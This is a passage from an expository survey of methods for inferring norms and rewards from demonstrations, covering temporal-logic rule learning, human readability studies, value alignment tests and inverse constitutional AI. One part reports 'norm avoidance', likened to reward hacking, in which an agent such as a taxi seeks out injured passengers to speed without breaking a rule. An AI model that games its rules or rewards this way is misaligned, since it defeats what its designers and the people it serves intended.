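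Suppose the rule is "always p" and p holds at every step of a trajectory except step 2. Skipping step 2 repairs the trajectory, so with γ = 0.9 the cost is 0.9² = 0.81. If p never held, the cost would be 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the maximum. The same method works for rules about order, because skipping a step makes its neighbours adjacent. If the fridge is open at steps 0 and 1 and shut from step 2, skipping either open step satisfies the fridge rule. The cost is 0.9, because skipping step 1 costs less than skipping step 0.

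This measure assigns only 0.12 to a breach at step 20, though few people would excuse a spill because it happened late. It also accounts for how long a breach lasts but not how bad it is. A robot that leaves a cup beside a laptop for the first ten steps scores 6.5, while one that pours the coffee into the keyboard at step 0 and then withdraws scores 1.

### How the method scores and searches

A low violation cost doesn't make a rule a good explanation, since the formula "always true" costs nothing whatever anyone does. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore subtract the cost of behaving at random in the same environment:

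score = violation cost of the demonstrations − violation cost of random behaviour

Lower scores are better. If p holds at half of the steps when someone acts at random, the random cost of "always p" averages 5. If the demonstrator broke the rule only at step 2, the rule scores 0.81 − 5 = −4.19, whereas "always true" scores 0.

This score has two versions. The state-based version uses only the states that occurred. It treats the demonstrator as acting at random after the recording stopped, so that a rule gets no credit for good behaviour that nobody saw. The action-based version calculates the average violation cost for someone who always acts as the demonstrator did in each situation, so it can detect an attempt that failed through bad luck.

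Longer formulas can fit behaviour more closely, so the method also favours formulas with fewer symbols. It returns the formulas that no other formula beats on both fit and length, and the designer decides how to weigh the two when choosing among them.

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length, so the search cannot try them all and uses genetic programming instead. Over 50 generations, it keeps a population of 100 formulas, swaps parts between them, changes other parts at random and retains the better ones. Kasenberg and Scheutz restricted the search to formulas that begin with "always".

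To score a formula, the program translates it into a finite automaton, the kind of small machine the 2017 critique suggested. For the fridge rule, the machine records whether the fridge was open a moment ago. The program then treats each combination of situation and machine state as a separate state. This gives the learner the memory that the tray robot lacked in its corridor. The memory comes from the candidate rule, so no designer has to plan for it in advance.

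### Trying to be good, and cleaning a room

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on two simulated tasks where they knew the rule the demonstrator was following. They ran the search 20 times for each version of the score.

SlimChance has a good state and a bad state, and the agent can either try or not try. Trying leads to the good state 1% of the time, and not trying never does. The demonstrator's rule was "always good", so it tried at every step. In three recordings of ten steps each, it reached the good state once.

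The state-based score recovered the true rule, "always good", in only 2 of the 20 runs. The other 18 returned "always false", which nothing can satisfy. The two formulas are equally short and scored nearly the same, because a demonstrator who almost never succeeds looks much like one with an impossible rule. The action-based score recovered "always good" in all 20 runs, but in five of them the search also returned "always (good or next good)", which fit better, scoring −0.94 against −0.46 for the true rule. The search kept "always good" because it was shorter, and a designer who cared only about fit would not have chosen it.

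CleaningWorld has 77 states and a robot vacuum cleaner with a small battery. The robot's rule was to keep vacuuming until the room is clean. It started with five units of dirt, vacuumed twice, recharged, vacuumed twice more and recharged again. CleaningWorld is deterministic, so all three recordings were identical. The search never returned the true rule as one of its best. It returned the same two shorter rules in every run, with both versions of the score.

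| Rule | Symbols | Action-based score |
|---|---|---|
| always (room clean) | 2 | −72.74 |
| always (eventually room clean) | 3 | −75.16 |
| always ((next vacuum) until room clean), the true rule | 5 | −75.11 |

The search generated the true rule, but "always eventually clean" is shorter and fits slightly better, so the search dropped the true rule. "Always clean" is a strange rule to learn from these recordings, since the room was never clean and one unit of dirt was left at the end. "Always clean" scores well because random behaviour would have violated it for longer.

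Kasenberg and Scheutz think that the shorter rules arguably describe the behaviour better than the true rule, since they lead to the same trajectories. The trajectories are the same in this room, but they would differ if the robot also had a mop. "Always eventually clean" would allow it to mop, while the true rule would require it to go on vacuuming. Writing the answer as a formula therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity found in IRL, but it does make it easier to notice. A person comparing the three rules can tell that they differ and think of the mop, which would be much harder with three tables of rewards for 77 states.

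The method was also slow. A CleaningWorld run took about nine hours with the action-based score and more than five with the state-based one, and Kasenberg and Scheutz say that much larger problems are infeasible. They concede that an ordinary reward function can express both of these rules and that IRL would probably find them faster. The work was motivated by rules in which the right action depends on what happened earlier, but neither test included one.

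### Consent to care

The comparison with IRL that Kasenberg and colleagues published in 2018 did include such a rule. A robot looks after a sick person who, at any step, has a 10% chance of signaling that they want care and a 10% chance of signaling that they don't. The robot should give care if the last signal was consent and hold back otherwise. The state records only whether there is a signal at the current step and whether the robot gave care at the previous one. In each of 500 trials, an IRL agent watched 30 correct demonstrations, each 30 steps long, and then acted wrongly on 30% to 70% of its own steps.

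The robot's last action already gives the state the history it needs, although Kasenberg and colleagues blame the failure on a lack of history. A robot that follows any new signal, and otherwise repeats its last action, obeys the norm perfectly. A reward of 1 for the right action in each of the six possible states would teach it to do so. The IRL agent failed because it could learn only one score for each state, regardless of the action taken there. The robot's action determines whether the next state records that it just gave care, while the next signal is random. Scoring states therefore makes giving care the better choice in every state or in none, so the robot is wrong about half the time. The experiment is evidence against rewards that depend only on the state. The tray robot is a better example of the general problem, because no reward based only on the current step would work there.

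They also did not show that norm inference could learn the consent rule. They say it could in principle but would take a long time. The rule's formula has 15 symbols, three times as many as the formula the search failed to pick out in CleaningWorld.

They also tested norm inference on demonstrators that had no norms. In each of 50 trials, a demonstrator moved around a four-by-four grid with a random reward on each square. The apprentice inferred rules from the demonstrator's movements and followed them, and in many trials it collected almost as much reward as the demonstrator. They take this as a reason to prefer norm inference when a demonstrator's motives are unknown. But like the calculating customer in the shop, these demonstrators didn't hold the norms inferred from their behavior.

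Kasenberg and colleagues accept the objection that someone has to supply the statements from which the rules are built. A robot that has no statement for "near a laptop" will never learn the office rule, however long it watches. But they point out that IRL usually needs a list of features too.

### When rules conflict

A household robot may have to choose between bringing coffee late and carrying it past a laptop. *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) gives each norm a weight, and the agent minimises the weighted sum of the violation costs. If keeping coffee away from the laptop has a weight of 3 and punctuality has a weight of 1, then, ignoring the discount, the robot will choose being two steps late over spending one step near the laptop. Weights could also separate minor breaches from serious ones, if someone states a separate norm against pouring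 coffee on the laptop.

Given a list of norms, the agent can learn their weights from behaviour by looking for the weights whose best policy comes closest to what the demonstrator did. As in IRL, the agent doesn't learn the reasons for the weights, but people can see which two norms are competing and argue about the narrower question of which should take priority.

Kasenberg mentions another limitation, that LTL has no operators for duties. "She always brushes her teeth" and "she always pays before leaving the shop" have the same form, though only the second describes something that others expect of her. An agent that infers both formulas needs other evidence, such as how people react when somebody breaks one of them, to tell which is a norm.

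### Later methods for learning rules

Most later methods learn from examples of both good and bad behaviour. Bad examples are often hard to get, and some, such as a car hitting pedestrians, are too dangerous to produce for training. In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) learn rules from good examples alone. The shortest rule that fits such examples is "true", which allows everything, so they limit the rule's length and look for one within that limit that allows as little as possible beyond the examples. Unlike Kasenberg and Scheutz, they don't need a model of the environment to work out what random behaviour would look like.

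This approach can err in the opposite direction by treating whatever nobody did as suspect. If everyone in the office happens to carry cups in the right hand, a robot that looks for the tightest rule may conclude that using the left hand is forbidden. Raising the limit on formula length makes this worse, because a longer formula can exclude more behavior.

Recordings can also contain errors. If a camera misses the moment when someone puts a lid on a cup, the recording shows a breach that never happened. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) replaces each recording with the set of all recordings that differ from it by at most k facts, and requires the rule to fit at least one member of each set. For a two-step recording with two facts per step and k = 1, the set has five members. In the paper's tests, this approach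 recovered rules closer to the true ones than an existing method did. The drawback is that a larger k lets more rules fit.

Another way to resolve ambiguity is to ask a person. The program in Roy and Huang's *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) lists every rule, up to a certain size, that fits the examples so far. It then finds a trajectory that one rule accepts and another rejects, and asks a person whether that trajectory is acceptable. Suppose a delivery robot should deliver each object before it picks up the next, but one candidate rule requires only that every pickup is eventually followed by a delivery. The program shows the person two pickups and then a delivery. When the person rejects this trajectory, the program discards the candidate rule.

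When the program kept asking questions until no rival rule remained, it identified all 36 rules in the tests, choosing from as many as 5.1 million candidates. After ten initial examples, it needed 6.2 further answers on average. But another program stood in for the person and never mislabelled a trajectory. Real people make mistakes, and a wrong answer can eliminate the true rule. In a similar experiment reported in *CEDAR* (2026), eight human counterexamples were enough to teach a Minecraft agent to sleep at night. One of the paper's authors supplied all the counterexamples, and the paper acknowledges that an incorrect one could teach the agent the wrong rule.

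People can also write the rules themselves and have the robot learn only the rest. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2023) uses signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that handles measurements and time limits, such as "stay at least 30 centimetres from the laptop for the first ten seconds". STL can also measure the margin by which a trajectory satisfies or breaks a rule. Here, a closest distance of 35 centimetres gives +5, and 20 centimetres gives −10. The robot ranks the demonstrations by these margins and learns a reward from the ranking, so it can learn from clumsy demonstrations and outperform its teachers. This is close to the hybrid of rules and rewards that Arnold et al. proposed in 2017. The method depends on people being able to write down the rule they mean.

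### Can people read the rules?

The main argument for formulas is that people can inspect them. Kasenberg and Scheutz put "interpretable" in their title but reported no test with readers. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from the previous decade that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, and none had tested the claim with people other than the authors.

They then ran an experiment with 62 people, some of whom knew formal logic. Each person saw 30 positions in a simple game of capture the flag, each with a set of STL rules for one team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could obey them. On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rule sets guaranteed a win, so somebody who always chose that answer would have scored about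 50%.

Many participants leaned towards approval, so they were usually right about valid rules but usually wrong about rules that allowed the team to lose. Approving a faulty rule is the more dangerous mistake for anyone who checks a robot before it starts work. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference, although people preferred the English. Participants familiar with formal logic did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

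The follow-up, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether working through examples helped people answer correctly. Some of the 55 participants had to construct trajectories that obeyed the rules before answering, and some of these also got feedback on whether they had succeeded. Accuracy was 62% for people who did no such exercise, 66% for those who did it without feedback, and 67% for those who did it with feedback. Guessing between the two possible answers would average 50%. The differences between groups were not statistically significant.

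These tasks are harder than reading a sentence. A person may understand "always eventually clean" and still fail to foresee everything a robot might do while obeying it. The rules were also much longer than the ones in CleaningWorld, with 17 to 49 symbols in the 2023 experiment and 43 to 97 in the follow-up. The results suggest that people can't reliably approve a robot's rules by looking at them, but this may not hold for rules of only three symbols.

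Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the simpler skill of understanding a formula. They started the project after a roboticist, introducing LTL at a seminar, made a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They asked students on a logic course and researchers who had used LTL to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

| Group | Errors when reading formulas | Errors when writing formulas |
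|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| Students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Many people had trouble with "until" because they forgot that the second statement has to come true. This can matter for rules like the consent rule in the 2018 study, which requires the robot to give care until the person withdraws consent. If a patient agrees to care and never withdraws consent, the formula is false however well the robot behaves. This did no harm in the simulation because the signals kept coming.

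Others assumed that the first statement has to stop being true when the second begins. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Eventually, Understanding*, in which a robot's motor is on until it reaches its destination. In English, "until" implies that the motor then stops, but the LTL formula allows it to keep running.

People made far more errors in writing rules than in reading them, which is a reason to learn rules from behaviour. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), participants showed how they wanted objects arranged and also specified the rule themselves. They tended to agree that the rule inferred from their demonstrations captured what they meant, and to disagree that their own specification did.

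More recent experiments with untrained readers are more encouraging. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes an interface through which people with no training in logic read and composed temporal queries about a simulated driver. They did well, though some mixed up "behind" and "in front of" and some ignored the constraints on what happened along the way. Prasad and colleagues do not ask people to read formulas. Their tool takes several candidate formulas for an English sentence, finds sequences of events that some of the formulas allow and others forbid, and asks the person to accept or reject each sequence. People who knew essentially no LTL gave a median of 8 to 13 judgements per problem. Judging a single sequence is much easier than judging everything that a rule permits, and may be a better use of people's time. An auditor would still need the formula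 to know what the robot will do in cases that nobody judged.

### The letter and the spirit

Even when everyone understands and agrees with a rule the robot has inferred, such as "never put a drink near a computer", the rule is only a rough guide to what people in the office want. It would stop the robot from bringing water to someone choking near a computer, but would let it put an open tin of paint beside the keyboard, because paint isn't a drink. A person who knows that the rule is meant to protect the computers gets both cases right without further instruction.

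Arnold and Scheutz call this the spirit of a norm. An engineer could add "unless someone is choking" and "or paint", but the list of exceptions has no obvious end. A robot that watches an ordinary week learns nothing about such cases, because people rarely choke at their desks or bring paint to work. Arnold and Scheutz argue that a robot has to combine learning from data with common-sense inference about what a norm is for. This is hard for a method that returns formulas, because each formula would have to come with its purpose, and the same behaviour usually fits several purposes.

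In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) describes a reinforcement learning agent that pursues its task while advisors, representing parties such as the user, the manufacturer and the police, judge whether it has broken a norm. People state the norms explicitly, and the advisors weigh arguments about whether each norm applies in the current situation. One argument can defeat a norm, and another can reinstate it by defeating the first. Each exception therefore has a reason that people can read and dispute. Finding these arguments by hand is laborious, so Alcaraz developed an algorithm that extracts them from data.

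An agent can also exploit exceptions to a norm. Suppose that a taxi may break the speed limit when it carries an injured passenger. An agent that earns more by driving fast may learn to seek out injured people. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score highly without doing what its designers wanted. The taxi never breaks a rule, so its trajectory has a violation cost of zero when checked against the formula. Another taxi may drive exactly the same route without doing anything wrong, because its next job happened to be an injured passenger.

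## Showing people what was learned and asking about the gaps

Most agents that learn from people learn a reward function, not a list of rules in temporal logic. If the reward function is a neural network, nobody can tell from its numbers whether the cup-carrying arm will keep away from a laptop. Some researchers therefore have agents learn rewards in a form that people can read. Others have the agent work out which parts of the reward its teacher left unclear and ask about them.

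### Readable forms

| Form | What the coffee arm might show | What a person can check | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on named features | Passing the laptop: 3; path length: 1 | Whether each listed feature counts, and how much | Anything that nobody listed |
| Decision tree | Is the laptop near? If so, does the cup have a lid? | Which conditions led to a particular score | The overall pattern, if the tree is large |
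| Program | A few lines of code that compute the score | The score for any situation they care to make up | Most of it, if they can't read code |
| Sample behaviour | The arm carries a cup across the table | Whether that route is acceptable | Why the arm took it, and what it would do elsewhere |
| Sentence | "Keep open cups away from laptops" | Whether they agree | How the agent applies it |

Weights are easiest to read as exchange rates. If the penalty is 3 for passing the laptop and 1 per unit of path length, the arm will go up to 3 units out of its way to avoid the laptop. A person can judge whether that detour is reasonable, which they can't do from the number 3 alone.

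The features can also be human values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method starts from a list of values that matter in a setting, then learns what each value means there and how much weight each agent gives it. They tested it on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. The drivers' weights were hard to learn because the values were correlated. If the quickest road is usually also the most comfortable, a driver who takes it reveals little about whether they care about speed or comfort.

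Somebody has to supply the features a robot uses, and these often differ from the ones people use. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reviewed over 100 robotics papers with this problem in mind. It concluded that adding structure to a robot's representation of its task makes it match people's representations better, but always takes more human effort.

A decision tree can express conditions that a weighted sum can't. Suppose the laptop matters only when the cup has no lid. A sum with one weight for being near the laptop and another for having no lid would also penalise an open cup at the far end of the table. A tree can first check whether the cup is near the laptop and then, only if it is, check for a lid. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) learned such trees from people's comparisons and found them broadly competitive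 with neural networks, even on difficult tasks with many features.

The training method affects how readable the tree is. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) describes a way to train the whole tree at once from comparisons, much like a neural network, and to check the result for signs of a misaligned reward. But according to *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023), trees trained this way mix several features in each question, which makes them far harder to read. For example, "Is 0.4 times the laptop distance plus 0.3 times the height less than 20?" is much harder to follow than "Is the laptop within 30 centimetres?" The aircraft method therefore builds its tree in stages, with only one feature in each question.

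*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the reward as a program. An evolutionary search improves the program until it accounts for the expert's demonstrations. An engineer can then run the program to see how it scores a situation that never came up, such as a full cup upside down over the keyboard.

### What people take in

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) argues that people can teach a robot more efficiently and effectively if they understand the gaps in what it has learned about their reward. This depends on people understanding the explanation correctly, and someone can find an explanation clear but still be wrong about what the robot has learned.

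*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) sorted reward explanations by the type of information they give and measured in experiments how well people understood the reward. As the number of features grew, people understood the reward less well and found the task more work. Giving them the reward directly was effective however complex the reward was, although complete or nearly complete information also meant more work. The next best approach was to give an abstraction of the reward. This reduced the workload, and people rated it more highly when there were many features.

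An arm with four features can probably just display its weights, but one with forty might do better to group some of them, such as laptops, phones and tablets under "electronics". However, a person who reads "avoids electronics" won't notice that the weight on phones is zero.

### A driving test for robots

A person can understand a reward and still not know whether it matches their own. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) looked for a short set of questions that would show whether a robot's reward matches a person's. They count a robot as aligned if every policy that is best by its own reward is also best by the person's.

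The word "every" matters here, as the two laptop routes show. Route A has length 1 and passes the laptop, while route B has length 2 and avoids it. If the person's penalty w for passing the laptop is 3, they want the robot to take B. A robot with w = 1 gives both routes a score of −2, so both are among its best routes and it may take either. In the extreme case, a robot whose reward is zero everywhere gives every option the same score, including whatever the person wants. Both robots would pass a test that checked only whether B was among their best routes.

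Brown and colleagues proved that a short test can establish exact alignment if the tester can ask about the robot's weights, its scores for particular states, the long-run value it expects, or its preferences between trajectories. For the two routes, one question is enough, because a robot that strictly prefers B has a w above 1 and will always choose B. Observing individual actions can't give the same certainty, because a robot indifferent between the routes might happen to take B every time someone is watching.

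A robot that passes the test in one room may fail it in another. If the route that avoids the laptop has length 3 instead of 2, the person with w = 3 still wants the robot to take it, but a robot with w = 1.5 now prefers the route past the laptop. Brown and colleagues showed that a tester who can design the test rooms and observe the robot's whole policy in each needs only two rooms to verify alignment across an infinite family of environments.

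These guarantees assume that the robot always maximises its reward, and that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the robot and the person share. They also assume that the person can write down their own reward, but someone who could do that would have less reason to teach the robot by demonstration. Brown and colleagues offer an approximate test for people who can only say which of two trajectories they prefer, and tried it on simulated driving. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem for engineers who write rewards by hand, by measuring how accurately a reward function encodes a particular person's preferences.

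### When the demonstrator wasn't paying attention

Sometimes the arm can tell that something is missing before anyone tests it. In the coffee example, the person was too busy keeping the cup upright to control its distance from the laptop. The usual noisy choice model has a single β, but Merker and colleagues give each feature its own:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁ × weight₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × weight₂ × feature₂ + …)

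If the person paid no attention to the laptop, its β is zero. Its weight is then multiplied by zero, so every weight fits the demonstrations equally well.

In the earlier example, seeing the person take route A reduced the arm's belief in w = 3 from 0.50 to 0.14. But if the arm knows that the person wasn't thinking about the laptop, the person would take A with probability 0.73 whichever value of w is right, so the belief stays at 0.50. The average penalty is then 1.5, so A scores −2.5 and B scores −2. The arm therefore takes B, the long way round, whereas an arm that assumed the person was paying attention would have gone past the laptop.

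The arm doesn't know what the person was thinking about, so it has to infer this from how much each feature varies. When people attend to a feature, it tends to come out much the same in every demonstration. Merker and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. It compares this with simulations in which a demonstrator either attended to the feature or ignored it. Some features vary a lot even when people are careful, so the raw figure means little on its own.
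3. It works out which set of neglected features best explains the variation. Four features have 16 possible sets and eight have 256, so a language model first removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task.
4. It names the neglected features in a sentence, such as "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.
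5. It learns the weights from both sets of demonstrations. The new ones count heavily for the features it asked about and the original ones count heavily for the rest.

A feature also varies widely when the person doesn't care about it. The method deals with this only indirectly, by relying on the language model to remove features that don't matter. It then asks the person how to handle the laptop, but not whether the laptop matters. Someone who is indifferent to laptops but has been told to focus on one may well steer around it to be helpful. Merker and colleagues suggest asking first whether the feature matters.

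The opposite error is also possible. If the laptop sat in a far corner throughout the teaching, its distance might hardly change, and the arm could wrongly infer that the teacher was deliberately controlling that distance.

In simulation, a teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, followed by up to five more in response to questions. The method recovered the teacher's reward faster than asking about features at random. It added little when the neglected feature was the cup's height above the table, because demonstrations that accounted for the other three features tended to do well on height too.

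### Twelve people and a real arm

Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. Each person taught it under three conditions. In one, the arm only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first carried the mug along the route it currently rated best. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. In each condition, the person gave three demonstrations to a robot that had learned too little about distance from people, and three to one that had learned too little about distance from laptops. The researchers added these to a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured how much the learned reward improved.

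| Before the person demonstrated | Change in normalised reward | Workload score | People who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Watched the arm's own attempt | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Heard which feature was unclear | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature had a small but statistically significant advantage. On this scale, 1 is the whole range of rewards among the test trajectories, so the gain was about 2% of that range. The differences in workload and preference were not significant. Some people who liked to watch the arm first said this gave them a concrete path to repair, while others preferred to hear what to concentrate on.

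Most of the gain came from how the method weighted the new demonstrations. When the researchers weighted all demonstrations equally, the result after an explanation was −0.017, about as bad as the others. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The explanation still helps justify the weighting, because nearly everyone who heard "distance to the laptop" reported concentrating on that feature, while people who had only watched the arm often misjudged which feature was the problem.

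The study doesn't test the whole method. The explanation always named the right feature, whereas a deployed arm would have to detect it and would sometimes be wrong. Participants heard all four goals at the start and were reminded of them before each condition, so the experiment was about directing their attention, not finding out what they wanted. The researchers also chose the "true" reward, giving all four features equal weight. The arm therefore came slightly closer to the researchers' standard, which may differ from what any of the 12 participants would have chosen.

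People also interpreted the sentence in two ways. Some kept the mug as far from the laptop as they could, while others moved it closer than they otherwise would have, apparently to show the arm a safe working distance. The spread in laptop distance was more than twice as large as with no guidance. An arm that asks "how far away is far enough?" might get more consistent answers. Merker and colleagues propose adding pictures of the intended behaviour.

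### A writing assistant's notes on its user

An agent can also express what it learns as a sentence. When someone edits an email that a language model drafted, the edits are evidence of their taste. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) have a language model explain each substantial edit with a short description of what the user seems to want, such as "bullet points, brief". The assistant stores these descriptions. When a new document arrives, it finds the most similar earlier documents, merges their descriptions into one, and adds the result to its instructions, without changing the underlying model.

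In the main tests, GPT-4 simulated the user, with a different hidden preference for each kind of document, and edited any draft that didn't match. Across 200 documents, the best versions of the method reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. Tailoring the descriptions to the document mattered. On the summaries, when an assistant learned one description from the early edits and used it for every document, its drafts needed more editing than those of an assistant that learned nothing.

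The researchers also ran small checks with people. A majority of seven evaluators preferred the method's summaries to those of the best rival method in 73% of 15 pairs. Three other people edited summaries to fit a taste that the researchers assigned to them, so they weren't teaching the assistant their own taste.

Gao and colleagues say an advantage of the descriptions is that users can read and rewrite them, but their experiments measured editing, not whether users could find and fix a mistake. Some descriptions did contain mistakes. For summaries of research papers, the simulated user wanted something like a tweet, in simple English and with emojis. The assistant's description mentioned emojis but also bullet points, which the user had never asked for. For film reviews, the assistant correctly learned a question-and-answer format, but late in the run it added "whimsical", although the user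 wanted direct, concise summaries.

Such mistakes can persist because of how the assistant keeps its notes. If the user barely edits a draft, the assistant saves the description it used as though the user had confirmed it. A user may leave in a little whimsy because removing it isn't worth the trouble, and the assistant then records it in the notes for later drafts. The assistant also stores only a numerical summary of each document, so someone reading through 200 descriptions wouldn't see which documents they came from. Correcting one description would affect only drafts for similar documents.

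The most accurate descriptions weren't always the most useful. Gao and colleagues checked whether each learned description was closer to the user's true taste for that kind of document than to their taste for any other kind. On emails, the version of the method that saved the most editing passed this check 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Another version passed 49% of the time but required about 50% more editing from the user. A developer who picks the version that saves the most work may therefore get a less accurate description of what the user wants.

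### Principles that predict the labels

Developers would like similar descriptions of the large datasets they use to train language models. In these datasets, people have marked one of two answers as better. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses it to judge answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from the judgements and looks for a constitution that would reproduce them.

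Their program shows a language model pairs of answers together with people's choices, and asks for principles that might explain each choice. It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and picks the first answer, the second, or neither if the principle isn't relevant. The program keeps the principles that most often lead the model to the answer people chose. The researchers test the finished list by having a model use it to judge pairs and counting how often the model's judgments match the original choices.

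When Findeis and colleagues created datasets from known principles, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry, the program often recovered something close to those principles. They then reversed every label in a set of real human judgements, so that a model's usual preferences would be a poor guide. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels. With a constitution learned from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the labels on new pairs. The constitution evidently gave the model information it would otherwise have lacked.

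Nobody held the reversed principles, and the same may be true of principles learned from real labels. One candidate principle, to prefer the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity", matched about 57% of the choices to which it applied in two large datasets, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Few people would endorse that principle, but longer answers often contain more information, so a person who wanted information would often choose an overlong answer despite its length. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show that the raters used any of the principles, and that several different lists may fit the same data equally well. Their software displays a warning about this with every constitution it produces.

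The warning matters most when the principles describe a group of people. Findeis and colleagues studied PRISM raters from one region who particularly liked a certain model, and found principles suggesting that these raters valued concise answers. The researchers used 30 pairs and held none back for testing. They note that when several explanations fit the data, someone with a prejudice about the group could choose the one that matches it.

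Finding a principle that predicts raters' labels can be useful even if no rater held it. For example, if "prefer the longer answer" predicts the labels, a model trained on them may learn to ramble. Developers can use the principle as a warning about the data, but they shouldn't present it as the reason people gave for their choices.

### One list, different verdicts

Two of the researchers behind inverse constitutional AI later examined its weaknesses with others. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) observe that a list of principles doesn't determine what to do when the principles conflict. Suppose one answer is more accurate, another is shorter and friendlier, and the list favours all three qualities. A majority vote among the principles picks the short, friendly answer, while a rule that puts accuracy first picks the accurate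 one. A language model that reads the list could choose either, and the list wouldn't show why.

They compared these ways of applying a constitution on three datasets with six language models. Given the same principles, a language model and a majority vote agreed on 73% of new pairs. The language model matched people's labels 64.5% of the time and the vote did so 60.7% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Some of the language model's advantage may come from preferences it already had, which would make the list of principles look like a better explanation than it is.

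Different models also apply the same principle differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they voted for the same answer about 73% of the time. The same model, asked twice, voted the same way 80.5% of the time. An auditor who reads "choose the more respectful answer" therefore needs to know which model applied that principle.

Clifford and colleagues tried to improve the principles by discarding weak ones early and having a model rewrite borderline ones using examples where they had failed. The language model and the majority vote then agreed 78% of the time and were almost equally accurate, at 65.5% and 64.6%. This is useful for accountability, because anyone can recount a vote. The rewriting didn't significantly improve agreement between different models about what each principle meant.

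### Asking people for their reasons

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example of how badly wrong a guess about a rater's reasons can be when it is based only on which reply they chose. A user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one reply, the chatbot apologises for not speaking the language and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the other, longer reply, it names the two words it doesn't understand and asks for more context. The rater preferred the longer reply, and wrote that the shorter one seemed a little snarky and its request for English dismissive. A model that saw only the choice might easily conclude that the rater values detail, and a chatbot trained on that conclusion could write long replies that are still dismissive.

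Bell and colleagues therefore build principles from the reasons that raters write down. A language model turns each reason into a general principle, and the program then groups and summarises these principles and keeps the ones that best predict the labels. The kept principles make up half of a ten-item constitution. The other half comes from general statements that people made about how AI should behave before they used the study's models.

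Fifty-one people saw this constitution and one that inverse constitutional AI had produced from the labels alone. Of these, 41 preferred the new constitution for their own use, and 43 rated it higher for moral grounding, while 2 rated the other higher. But when 50 other people rated principles from both constitutions one at a time, the ratings were almost the same for each.

The survey can't show how much the raters' reasons contributed, because the new constitution also drew on the general statements. Those statements mentioned safety about four times as often as the raters' reasons did, and fairness about sixteen times as often. Participants who said they valued safety, ethics or fairness all preferred the new constitution, so the general statements may account for much of its success. A fairer test would leave out the general statements and compare principles built from labels with principles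 built from the reasons for those labels.

Written reasons also have weaknesses. Ghafouri and colleagues argued that some raters make up a preference on the spot. Those raters could make up a reason just as quickly. Even a sincere reason may leave out influences the rater didn't notice, such as an answer's length. But if a rater writes "this seems dismissive", someone can ask them about it later, which isn't possible with a principle that a model guessed on their behalf.

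Bell and colleagues regard their constitutions as candidates that the people affected should discuss and ratify before a developer uses them. Ratification would give people a chance to reject a principle, though it wouldn't establish that anybody held that principle when choosing between two answers. Raters who read "prefer the longer answer" might well reject it, even if they had usually chosen the longer one. The developer would then have to decide whether to train on the raters' choices or on what they said when asked.

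## Giving a reason that names the norm

Once an agent has explicit rules, it can cite them when somebody asks why it did something. *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (Langley, 2019) defines explainable agency as the ability to give one's reasons when asked, and normative agency as following the norms of one's society as far as one can. An agent has justified agency if it follows those norms and also cites them to explain what it did.

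Langley's example is a man who drives a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. He speeds, runs red lights and drives along a pavement, though he takes care not to hit other cars. When asked about it later, he says he thought his friend might die, and that this mattered more than the traffic laws. He defends breaking several norms by appealing to another that outranks them.

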